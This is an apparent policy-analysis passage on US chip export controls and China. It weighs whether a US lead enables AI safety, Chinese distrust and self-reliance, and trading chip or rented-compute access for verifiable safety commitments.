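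A longer lead would help only if the United States used it for safety. Trump told Newsmax (2026) in April that the United States was ahead and that China would not take the lead "as long as we're smart". In the November interview he put the lead at about a year, longer than most estimates, and still gave China as the reason not to accept stricter rules. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence that a lead can allow caution, though both companies stopped because something had gone wrong, and neither said that China's lack of chips had made it possible to stop.

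### Distrust and self-reliance

Critics reply that the controls make China less willing to cooperate and more determined to make its own chips. In July 2023, nine months after the first controls, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was maliciously obstructing others' technological development. Chinese officials repeated the complaint at the Geneva talks. The controls may also make American safety proposals look like another way to hold China back.

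This distrust has not prevented small agreements. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the latest rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting is weak evidence about whether an agreement requiring inspectors inside data centers could survive new controls, because that would need much more trust.

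The evidence that chip controls speed up Chinese innovation is mixed. Abiri points to DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on slower chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The shortage gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to use each chip more efficiently, though the widely quoted training cost of $6 million leaves out much of what the company spent. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls increased their research spending and patents. But more research may not produce chips that match Nvidia's, and chip companies may have spent more because demand for AI was growing.

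China had also been seeking self-reliance long before the 2022 chip controls. Xi called in 2018 for the country to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 for it to master advanced chips. The controls probably made self-reliance more urgent, but lifting them would not end the policy. China has discouraged purchases of the H20, which suggests that Beijing will sometimes give up useful American chips to protect its own industry.

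In an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published in July 2026, Sebastian Mallaby goes further, suggesting that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilizing because the only country ever to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had any. The comparison is weak because the United States used the bombs to end a war already under way, and did not use them again in the four years before the Soviet Union had its own. The two countries also came close to nuclear war in 1962, when both had nuclear weapons.

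### Controls as something to trade

A third view is that the United States should offer to relax its controls in exchange for something it wants. The Trump administration has already traded chip access for minerals and money. When it allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Lutnick said this was part of the deal for rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The government later asked Nvidia for a share of the revenue and set a larger share for the H200.

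There is no public record of the US government trading chip access for an AI safety commitment from China. None of the published terms from the presidents' meetings in 2025 and 2026 makes chip sales depend on how China develops AI, and when the November rule took effect, the US had announced no condition that China could meet to have it lifted. The US may have offered such a trade privately, but neither country's behavior suggests that it did.

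Part of the reason may be that few American officials think they need to bargain with China for safety. Factories faced shutdowns without scarce magnets, whereas the benefit of Chinese restraint in AI is uncertain, and a president who calls the danger a hoax would not concede much for it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took the danger more seriously but doubted that a large bargain was possible. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called competition a "chronic condition" of the relationship. He preferred to compete hard within limits that prevent conflict.

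The exchange would also be hard to enforce. China could abandon its promise of restraint at any time after receiving the chips, and the United States could not take them back. Rented computing power would be safer to trade, because the owner can switch it off. Under the new licenses, the United States could let foreign data centers serve Chinese companies that accepted safety tests, and refuse to renew the licenses of data centers whose customers broke the terms.

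The licenses could also make an agreement easier to verify. To comply, chip suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, including who owns those customers. These records could help inspectors find large training projects outside China. The threshold of 750 chips is far below the roughly 17,000 that a breakout might need in Gan's baseline. But the rule doesn't create these records inside China, where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

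Beijing might also refuse the offer of rented computing power, because Washington could withdraw it from Chinese companies during a crisis. Beijing has already discouraged those companies from buying American chips, even though Washington could not take those back. Rented access would appeal most while Chinese chips remain far behind, so the United States will have less to offer if China becomes self-reliant.
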